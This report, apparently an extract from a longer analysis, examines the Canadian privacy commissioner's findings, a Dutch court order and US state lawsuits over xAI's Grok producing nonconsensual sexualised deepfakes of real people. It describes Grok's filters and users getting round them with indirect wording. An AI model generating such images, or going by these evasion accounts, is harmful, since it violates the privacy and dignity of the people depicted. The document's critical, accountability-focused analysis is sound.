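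The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada was already investigating X over its use of personal information to train AI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026). For the Grok investigation, the office used written submissions from the companies and public sources such as news reports. Its findings are therefore good evidence of what the companies say they did and what they could not document, but weaker evidence of how Grok behaved, which someone would have to test directly.

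### Consent and appropriate purposes

Canadian law generally requires an organisation to have a person's knowledge and consent before it collects, uses or discloses their personal information. Even with consent, it may do so only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Dufresne found that X and xAI had broken both rules.

Guidelines from the privacy commissioner's office generally call for express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. The commissioner found that sexualised deepfakes met all three conditions. The companies acknowledged that they had no process for getting consent from the people shown.

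X argued that users are responsible for any use of personal information when they instruct @Grok to make an image, because that use is "initiated and determined by the user". xAI took the same position. Both also said that users have "personal" and "artistic" purposes, for which the law would not require the companies to get consent.

Dufresne considered X and xAI accountable for what Grok produces, whoever typed the request. His main reason was that the law covers organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activity, as both companies do. Under its own privacy policy, xAI may collect users' prompts, the files they upload and Grok's responses. The companies also built the tool, host it and offer it to the public.

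This reasoning distinguishes Grok from photo-editing software on a home computer, whose maker may never receive the photo. But taken literally, it is very broad, because online photo editors and storage services also handle pictures of people who have not consented. Foreseeable misuse would be a narrower basis for liability. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the findings as a sign that AI developers may remain accountable for such misuse. xAI would find it hard to contest liability on that basis, because its own risk assessment had described this kind of misuse.

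On the second rule, Dufresne accepted that the companies had a legitimate business interest in an image generator, but not in one that allows nonconsensual sexualised deepfakes. He weighed the sensitivity of the images and the harm to the people shown against the benefits. He found that robust safeguards at launch could have protected people at a comparable cost, though he gave no figures. The rival chatbots' refusals in the Reuters test support his view that such safeguards were feasible, although xAI would need a more precise filter than its rivals because of its policy on adult content.

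The commissioner conceded that checking the consent of everyone shown may be impractical on a social network or an open chatbot. He did not think this excused the companies, because their own design choices had created the difficulty. In practice, if they cannot check consent, they have to block all sexualised images of real people. This goes well beyond the January pledge, which concerned edits by one account.

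### The safeguards before January

xAI said that it had several layers of protection before the scandal. Its acceptable use policy banned sexualising children and depicting real people pornographically. Classifiers checked what users typed and what Grok produced, partly by looking for particular words such as "child". xAI also moderated content and compared images with lists of known child abuse material, including one from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). This kind of comparison uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a file, so a company can recognise a known image without keeping a copy of it.

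Most of the safeguards xAI gave as examples concern children. Filtering for the word "child" or checking against a list of known abuse images would not stop someone from using Grok to undress an actress in a picture. A filter on finished pictures might, but the commissioner's summary of xAI's submissions includes no explanation of how well that filter could recognise real adults.

xAI's reporting of child abuse material also had problems. In a letter to the US senator Chuck Grassley, xAI wrote that NCMEC had told it in late 2025 that its reports lacked details useful to law enforcement. By 10 January, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information. It was evidently finding many offenders, but finding them after the event does not prevent the images.

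### What changed, and when

The commissioner's report gives the companies' own dates for the measures they added after the scandal began.

| Date | Measure, as the companies describe it | Service |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | Crisis protocol and first "sweeps" for prohibited content | Mainly X |
| 8 January | Block on requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | @Grok |
| 8 January | Image generation for paying subscribers only | @Grok |
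| 14 January | Extension of the 8 January block to all users | Grok on X and Standalone Grok |
| 16 and 22 January | Stricter internal guidelines on unwanted sexual content | X |
| By June | No image or video generation for non-paying users in the Imagine tab, and a limit on how much they can generate in the Chat tab | Standalone Grok |
| By June | Better detection of requests to remove or alter clothing and of images of minors, plus checks of social media | xAI's services |

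Some of these dates differ from those the companies announced publicly. The difference over the paying-subscriber limit is trivial. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Grok account announced the limit on Friday 9 January. xAI may have activated it the evening before.

The difference over the block matters more. According to the companies' submissions, a block on @Grok had already been running for six days when X announced the pledge, and on 14 January it was extended to Grok on X and Standalone Grok. The part of X's statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) names the Grok account and Grok on X, but not the standalone app or website. X therefore seems to have announced an old measure and left out a new one that would have applied to Grok.com.

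There is some reason to doubt the earlier date. On 9 January a spokesperson for the British prime minister said that the limit had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". If xAI had already blocked those images for subscribers too, X could simply have said so. Instead, a representative told Nolan that X was "looking into" the new restrictions.

However, AI Forensics measured a sharp drop in the share of images showing people in minimal attire, and most of that drop came before the pledge. Limiting who can use the tool should reduce the number of images more than the proportion that are sexualised, so some kind of filter was probably working before the announcement. The filter may have been incomplete, or xAI may have introduced it in stages.

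The block did not stop everything. The commissioner reported that xAI "prevented" @Grok from responding to such requests on 8 January, yet the Delft researchers found it still making such images in February and March. The private chatbot also failed most of Reuters' tests in late January, after its own block had supposedly begun.

#### Limits for people who do not pay

The January limit applied only to @Grok, so anyone could still make images in the standalone app without paying, as TechSpot pointed out. xAI did not tell the commissioner about the restrictions on the Imagine and Chat tabs until it replied to his preliminary findings. It described those restrictions as recent, so Grok Imagine may have remained free to use for months.

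A paywall reduces the number of users, and payment records may help investigators trace them, but it doesn't restrict what Grok will make for someone who has paid. Henry Ajder told Nolan that users could give false details and temporary payment methods, and that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution". Ashley St. Clair said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The paywall was probably useful for reducing casual abuse, but much less useful against the persistent users who made a large share of the images in the Delft sample.

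#### Checks of social media

xAI also told the commissioner that it had begun checking social media sites for content that might violate its policies, and X said it was doing further checks of its own platform. These checks could catch material that no one has reported. As the companies describe them, though, they cover what people post on social networks. They would not necessarily find a page on Grok.com whose link was circulating somewhere else, even though xAI hosts the page itself.

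At least some of the material WIRED found had been shared on X, so the checks had either missed it or not yet reached it.

xAI was still developing and testing another safeguard, one that considers the context of a user's prompts. It might help with the indirect wording that users relied on in June, and the Delft researchers recommended something similar. But the companies had known since the turn of the year that people were using innocent-looking words to get round the filters, and this safeguard was not finished five months later.

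### Risk assessments that missed the risk

Both companies had written privacy impact assessments, in which an organisation works out how a product might harm people's privacy and how to prevent it. X's assessment covered Aurora, the model that Grok Imagine replaced. X did not update it to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after the release and two months after the scandal.

The updated version mentions an "Incident Response Protocol" without explaining what it involves. X claimed in the same document that the events of late December showed "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". Dufresne disagreed. The claim is strange because @Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of sexualised images during that period.

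xAI had assessed Grok in general but not @Grok separately. It argued that @Grok involved no new processing of data and was only another way to reach existing services. In a narrow technical sense this may be true, since the same model makes the picture either way. But @Grok's pictures are public, and this publicity did much of the harm. Dufresne was right to want a separate assessment.

The commissioner also linked the harm on X to the "Edit Image" button, which is less convincing because most of the abuse was done without it.

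xAI had thought about malicious use. Its assessment noted that someone could use the model to make photorealistic images for "sexual exploitation/ blackmail/ financial exploitation". Besides its other safeguards, it relied on limiting how many requests a person could make without logging in, which would push would-be abusers towards accounts that xAI could ban. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

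This limit might work against a few determined abusers, but not against large numbers of users. If each user could make only ten pictures a day, 200,000 users could still make two million. The limit also applied only to people who had not logged in, and tagging @Grok requires an X account, so it could not have slowed the January surge.

The assessment is better evidence of what xAI knew than the former employees' accounts of warnings, because it is the company's own document. It shows that xAI recognised the danger but badly underestimated how many people would take part.

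### Eleven days

X started its crisis protocol on 28 December. The main technical measures came eleven days later on @Grok, on 8 January, and on standalone Grok on 14 January. Dufresne called the response insufficient and untimely.

In between, the companies searched for prohibited content, removed some of it and took action against users. They could also have stopped the images by switching off image generation on @Grok until they had a better filter. Changing a filter that serves millions of people takes time, and a rushed one may block many harmless requests. When xAI restricted the feature on 8 January, it cut off most users at once. The same step on 28 December would have come before almost the entire surge.

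### "Approximately half" of an unknown number

In March, X told the commissioner that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. X did not give the number of violations before or after the reduction.

X could truthfully say that Grok's violations had halved whether the weekly total had fallen from, say, 2,000 to 1,000 or from 400,000 to 200,000.

The change in the number of users makes the claim even harder to interpret. Suppose Grok made 100,000 images a day before the restrictions and 10,000 of them, or 10 per cent, were violations. If the paywall cut the total to 20,000 images and 5,000 were violations, the number of violations would halve but the rate would rise to 25 per cent. The safeguards would look better on X's measure even though each image would be two and a half times as likely to be a violation.

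The recorded fall in violations could also understate the real one, because X can count only the violations it detects. If it first detected a tenth of them and later a fifth, because it was looking harder, a halving of the recorded number would mean the true number had fallen by three quarters.

X's figure is also surprisingly small. AI Forensics' samples suggest that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell by more than four fifths, and the total number of images fell too. X may have measured from a later date, when numbers were already lower, or counted a different kind of content. For example, AI Forensics' samples would include pictures of invented women in bikinis, which might not break X's rules.

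X gave the commissioner one exact number. By 6 March, it had removed 126 posts that it identified as child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate imagery, based on reports from users in Canada. The count depends on users noticing and reporting posts, so it is a very poor guide to how many such posts there were.

There was even less evidence for Standalone Grok, where WIRED found the pages. xAI had no reliable count of harmful deepfakes and gave no measurements of how well its changes had worked.

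Some coverage, including Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, reported as fact that the companies' efforts had reduced incidents by 50 per cent. The commissioner's report attributes that figure to X and questions what it means. Dufresne thought the reduction inadequate even if the figure was true. "Reducing it by half, to me, is not enough", he told reporters, and he said the number had to fall to zero or almost zero. That is a demanding standard for a company that allows adult content. His request that the companies prove their safeguards worked was easier to justify.

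### Five recommendations, one refusal

Dufresne sent the companies his preliminary findings and five recommendations. They disagreed with his conclusions but accepted four of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient | Immediately | Refused |
| Create a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with image tools and other new products | Six months | Accepted, though the companies say they already have such processes |
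| Provide an independent audit of the safeguards on all three services, with statistics | Every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Document regular, proactive monitoring for sexualised deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on warnings to users and on better reporting and assessment systems | Three months | Accepted |

The companies argued that their newer safeguards made a suspension unnecessary. Dufresne wanted one partly because it would give them a reason to hurry. "So press pause, fix the issue", he said, according to insauga's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). A suspension would also have stopped people from making harmless pictures, which is a real objection to it. But it would have required xAI to show that Grok Imagine was safe before people used it again, whereas the measures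 xAI accepted keep the tool available while evidence of its safety is still being gathered.

The audit may be the most useful of the accepted measures. An independent auditor could test all three services with the same prompts and repeat the test later to show whether the filters were improving. The audit's usefulness depends largely on what the auditor can see and who chooses the prompts.

The companies also promised quarterly reports on their safeguards, with statistics and supporting evidence. If the deadlines run from 11 June, the three-month update was due around 11 September and the six-month documents are due around 11 December. By early December neither the commissioner nor the companies appear to have published a quarterly report, an audit or any other follow-up, so outsiders still cannot check the claimed halving. The companies may have met their deadlines so far, because they promised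 the reports to the commissioner and not to the public.

### What the commissioner can do

Dufresne classed the complaint as well-founded but did not consider it resolved. At his press conference, he said xAI was still breaking the law, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. "I can't force them to do it," he said of the suspension. He cannot fine the companies or order them to act.

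The commissioner can instead apply to the Federal Court. Under the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), he must normally apply within a year of the report, so by about June 2027, although the court can allow more time. The court can order a company to correct its practices and publish a notice of the changes, and it can award damages, including for humiliation.

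A court would take a fresh look at the evidence rather than simply enforce the report. *How to apply for a Federal Court hearing under PIPEDA*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, explains that the applicant has to prove that the company broke the law. X and xAI could therefore argue again that users are responsible. The process can also take years. The office published its findings against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica affair in April 2019, and the Federal Court of Appeal ruled in the office's favour only in September 2024.

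The damages would do little directly for the women in the images, because the law awards damages to the complainant and Dufresne started this case himself. A woman seeking compensation under this law would probably have to file her own complaint first. The commissioner could discontinue her complaint because he had already reported on the matter, but according to his office's guide, she could then go to court.

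Dufresne used the case to ask for the power to issue fines and binding orders. On 15 June, four days after his report, the government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace much of the current private-sector privacy law. The bill would give those powers to a new regulator and narrow the commissioner's role, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*. Fines could reach $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue for the most serious offences, iNFOnews reported. As of July, the House of Commons had not debated the bill at second reading.

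## Court orders and lawsuits over Grok's safeguards

Canada's privacy commissioner could only recommend that xAI suspend its image generator, but on 26 March 2026 a judge in Amsterdam had ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their consent. The penalty was €100,000 for each day xAI failed to comply. *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes this as the first binding order from a European court against an AI image generator over nonconsensual sexual content. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued xAI and its sister companies, alleging that they had misled the public about Grok's safeguards.

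### Offlimits and the test of 9 March

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works to prevent online sexual abuse, sued xAI, X Corp. and the Irish company that runs X in most of Europe after concluding that regulators were moving too slowly. Fonds Slachtofferhulp, a victim support fund, backed the lawsuit. Offlimits used a *kort geding*, a fast procedure in which a Dutch judge can issue interim orders without a full trial.

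Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), the court's written judgment, records that Offlimits demanded on 4 February that the companies stop Grok from making undressing images of real people and sexual images of children. Offlimits got no reply at first and served its summons on 24 February. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could currently make nonconsensual intimate images of real, identifiable people. The denial covered Grok on X, the chatbot at Grok.com and the @Grok account.

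The two sides met on 9 March, three days before the hearing. Offlimits said its tests were still producing such material. The companies said it gave no details, and they asked for the exact prompts, the account and the dates. Offlimits ran more tests after the meeting and sent the results two days later. They included a video that Grok had made from a photo of a real person without checking whether that person consented. The judge said the video placed the person in a sexualised context, which is broader than nudity, and concluded that Grok was still helping people make nonconsensual undressing images. Offlimits said users could do this easily with both free and paid accounts.

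The companies had denied that Grok could make such images at all, so a single video was enough to refute the denial, though it does not show how often Grok would comply. The judge treated the denial as written on the day of the test, but the letter was written three days earlier. The error hardly matters, because the companies maintained their position at the hearing.

Other evidence contradicts them. The Delft researchers were collecting @Grok's public conversations that same month and found sexualised images of real people throughout the period, although the mildest might not count as "intimate". Offlimits had also given the court a Guardian article from 16 January, two days after the pledge. The newspaper had used Grok to turn photos of real, fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and was able to post the results on X with no sign of moderation. The pledge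 covered image editing but did not mention video.

### Why the judge found xAI's measures insufficient

The companies told the court that they shared Offlimits' aims. They said xAI had strengthened its protections against sexual images of children on 4 January and its blocks on undressing real people on 20 January. They also argued that nobody could make images through @Grok anonymously any more, because only paying subscribers could make them.

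xAI gave the Canadian commissioner a slightly earlier date, saying its block had covered Standalone Grok since 14 January. Both dates could be true, because the lawyers' letter says "as of at least 20 January". Neither date helps xAI much, because the private chatbot still failed most of Reuters' tests a week later.

xAI's main technical defence was that no company can guarantee 100 per cent compliance. This is very probably true of any filter that has to interpret millions of requests. The judge's objection was that the companies had also said it was impossible to make child abuse images with Grok, and both statements could not be right. The judge also saw no reason why the January measures should cover Grok on X and the chatbot at Grok.com but apparently not the standalone app.

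The companies had tried Offlimits' prompts and Grok on X had refused them, but the judge did not think this removed the doubt. A refusal on one service is little evidence about the others, and a chatbot may refuse a prompt that it accepted three days earlier. xAI could also have blocked those prompts after Offlimits disclosed them, though it had only about a day to do so.

The companies had not tested any prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such prompts are prohibited. This is an obstacle to testing, since making an abuse image may be a crime even when the purpose is to test a filter. But it left the companies with no test results to support their claim that Grok could not make such images.

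Offlimits' evidence on this point was less clear than its video. It had produced pictures of a girl it said was about 14, one in a partly see-through top. The girl did not exist, so nobody could establish her age, and the judge did not rule on the picture's legal status. The judge still thought the pictures showed that users could test the limits of what Grok would make.

#### Responsibility for what users request

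xAI argued here too that users make the images and Grok is only their instrument. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. This is narrower than the Canadian commissioner's conclusion that the companies were accountable for Grok's output. It was enough for an order about the future, but a woman who wanted damages from xAI would still have to win the argument about liability.

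The ban on undressing rests on the EU's data protection law, because Grok processes personal data when it puts a real person's face into a video. That law doesn't cover sexual images of invented children, so the judge relied on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts for those.

### The orders and how far they reach

| Company | Order |
|---|---|
| xAI | Not to generate or distribute sexual images that partly or fully undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent |
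| xAI | Not to make, distribute, offer, display or possess child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands using Grok |
| X Corp. | Not to offer Grok on X while Grok breaches the ban on undressing |
| X's Irish company | Not to offer Grok on X while Grok breaches either ban |

Each company also had to explain to Offlimits in writing how it had complied. A company that fails to comply must pay €100,000 for every day or part of a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) and the European Audiovisual Observatory both mention a single cap of €10 million, but the judgment sets one for each of the three companies, so the total could reach €30 million if all three failed to comply for 100 days.

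Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) calls these payments fines, but they would go to Offlimits, not the state. Under Dutch law Offlimits can collect them without winning a second case, and a company that disputes a breach has to go to court to stop it. The orders took effect immediately, so an appeal alone would not suspend them.

The judge wrote that the companies would owe nothing if they had made these images impossible, as they claimed. That standard is harsh if they were right that perfect compliance is technically impossible, because one image of one Dutch resident could cost them €100,000. But xAI could avoid most of the risk by refusing all sexual edits of real people's photos, even when the person has consented. The order makes it expensive for xAI to try a more permissive policy.

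Legally, the ban on undressing protects only people who live in the Netherlands, and the judge did not order xAI to withdraw the function everywhere. Offlimits reads the order as a worldwide ban. Its argument is convincing as a practical matter, because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives, and anyone it undresses might be a Dutch resident.

This limits the order's effect on the material WIRED found in June. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ashley St. Clair live in the United States, so a video of either woman would not trigger a penalty, even if Grok made it after 26 March. If Grok could still make such videos of American women, it could probably have made them of Dutch women too, but someone would have to find an example before a penalty could apply.

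### What Virginia and Oregon allege

Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits in their state courts on 23 November 2026. Both name SpaceX, X Corp. and the two companies formerly called xAI and now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. No court has ruled on the allegations.

In January, the attorneys general of both states had already joined a letter to xAI from the attorneys general of more than 30 states and territories. The letter asked xAI to remove nonconsensual intimate images that Grok had already made, act against the users responsible and let all X users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. xAI had therefore known since January that the states wanted existing images removed as well as new ones blocked, which bears on the June findings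 regardless of when users made the pages that WIRED opened.

The city of Baltimore had tried a similar legal route in March. Its *Complaint* (2026) sought civil penalties and an injunction under a local consumer protection ordinance.

#### The claim that the companies misled people

Both states argue that the companies gave the public false assurances about safeguards against nonconsensual sexual images, including images of children. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains the states' shared theory that these assurances gave Grok's users and anyone sharing pictures on X reason to expect some protection. Under this theory, the misled consumers would include a woman who never used Grok but posted her holiday pictures on X because she believed strangers could not digitally undress her there.

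Virginia says the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed the risks. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote in the complaint that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). He alleges that the companies removed industry-standard protections and promoted "spicy mode" to win tens of millions of users for a product that was lagging behind its rivals. Former employees gave the Washington Post a similar account of the pressure for growth, though neither account has yet been tested in court.

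Consumer law helps the states because Section 230 concerns content from other people and gives little protection to a company's own statements. If X told its users that Grok would not undress them, X is the speaker of that statement, regardless of who later typed the prompts.

#### Oregon's claim about the product itself

Oregon goes further, saying the companies failed to disclose significant defects they knew about when people received the product. It also says that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice, a legal term for conduct so unfair that the law forbids it even without a false statement. Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, said the companies "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney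 General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026).

If a court accepts that claim, xAI could not escape liability by showing that its statements were accurate or by adding a warning to its terms of service. The claim is probably harder to win than the one about misleading statements. xAI can argue that the claim is really about what users did with a lawful tool, and Section 230 would be more relevant here than it is to X's own promises. The states can answer that Grok made the pictures, and they can cite the rival chatbots that refused the same requests from Reuters' reporters as evidence that adequate safeguards were available.

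#### What the states want

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | To stop the alleged violations | A permanent injunction |
| Money | Restitution for consumers, and the return of gains from any violations | The return of gains from any violations |
| Maximum civil penalty | $2,500 for each wilful violation | $25,000 for each wilful violation |

The total penalty depends more on how the courts count violations than on the maximum for each one. Oregon wants its court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. As hypothetical examples, 40 wilful violations would carry a maximum penalty of $1 million, which is negligible for SpaceX, while one wilful violation for each of 100,000 affected users would carry a maximum of $2.5 billion.

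*Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Oregon wants xAI to surrender any profits it made from the tool. Those profits could be hard to calculate because xAI sells subscriptions that include many features. The state would have to show how much of the subscription income came from the image tool, and perhaps how much came from abuse. In January, @Grok's image tools were restricted to paying subscribers, which might help the state because it tied the feature more closely to revenue.

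An injunction may be the most valuable remedy for women in the images, but its effect would depend on its wording. An order to stop making misleading claims could change only Grok's advertising, while an order to block sexualised edits of real people would change Grok itself. With the second kind of order, the court would need a way to check compliance, such as the independent audits that the companies promised in Canada.

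### X's reply

X's safety team published a statement on the day the states sued, and Silverman (2026) quotes much of it in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. The company said that "protecting children is non-negotiable" and that X and Grok had no place for sexual content involving minors or explicit images of real people made without their consent. It blamed users who had deliberately broken its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that it "acted promptly" to tighten the protections when some of them succeeded earlier in the year, and that it was still testing and adjusting them.

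Some users did try to get round the filters, as the indirect prompts behind the June material suggest, but that doesn't explain the plain requests of early January or the Reuters test, in which reporters told Grok that the person had not consented. "Promptly" also overstates the speed of a response that took eleven days and that the Canadian commissioner called untimely.

In November, the company described the protections as "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people". This describes their purpose, so it could be true even if they often failed. The statement also concerns explicit images, whereas the January pledge had covered revealing clothing such as bikinis. A picture of an actress in a bikini could therefore break the pledge without contradicting the November statement.

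### Whether Grok can still do harm and whether the statements were true

The Dutch judge had to decide whether Grok could still harm people. For the claims that Virginia and Oregon share, the courts will have to decide whether the companies misled consumers when they made their statements. The answers may well differ. If xAI had openly warned that Grok would undress real people on request, a deception claim would be weak, but the Dutch judge would still have had good reason to stop Grok from doing so. The states could still seek penalties for false assurances xAI gave in January even if it had fixed every fault by November and had no further Dutch penalties to fear. Oregon's claim about unconscionable conduct is closer to the Dutch question because it concerns what Grok could do when the companies offered it.

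The burden of proof also differs. In Amsterdam, Offlimits had to raise a well-founded doubt, and the companies then lost because they could not give concrete evidence that their measures worked. Virginia and Oregon will have to prove their cases at a full trial if the companies contest them. The Dutch ruling is therefore of little use as proof in the American cases, although the states could use the companies' letter of 6 March to show how confidently the companies described the safeguards.

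A claim about misleading statements depends heavily on their exact wording. American courts often treat vague praise of a product as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on, and X's reference in April to "extensive safeguards" might be too vague to support a claim. The January pledge is more specific, because X named an account and a kind of edit. X could still argue that it promised only to introduce "technological measures" and did so. That defence would be weak if an ordinary reader took the statement to mean that the edits had stopped, since a literally accurate statement can still mislead.

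The two questions also call for different evidence. Finding out whether Grok can still do harm requires testing it now. Popular AI reports that, according to Virginia, state investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued. If they were testing the image tools, those results would fit the earlier pattern, in which Grok refused some requests and accepted others that were much the same. Evidence that a statement was misleading has to show what was true when the statement was made. The undated pages WIRED found are therefore weak evidence against claims that xAI had blocked new images, but better evidence against claims about monitoring and removal.

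### Regulators, class actions and the EU ban

Ofcom and the European Commission opened their investigations of X in January. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform in the EU, and it said at the start that those risks appeared to have materialised. Fortune (2026) noted that a breach of the Digital Services Act could cost X up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission's investigation covers Grok's functions on X, so the posts that WIRED found there are more relevant to it than the pages on Grok.com. In the United States, an anonymous woman filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI in a federal court in California on 23 January, for herself and others in the same position. Class actions could help women who cannot afford a case of their own, though a judge first has to agree that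 their claims are similar enough to try together. In September, a California judge refused to send one proposed class action to Texas, which removed one obstacle but did not decide whether xAI was at fault.

The newest European rule applies to the generator itself. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned nudification apps and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image tools. In broad terms, a company that offers one in the EU must take reasonable measures to stop it from making intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. This should apply to Grok's app and website as well as to Grok on X, which would close a gap that AI Forensics pointed out in January.

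"Reasonable" measures need not be perfect, so xAI's argument that no system can stop all abuse should carry more weight under the AI Act than it did in Amsterdam. xAI would still have to explain why its measures were reasonable if competitors' chatbots refused the same requests, and its decision to allow sexual images of invented adults would make that harder. Pictures of women in bikinis may fall outside the ban, as they mostly fall outside the American Take It Down Act. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company the size of SpaceX, 7 per cent of turnover could far exceed the €30 million at stake in the Dutch case.
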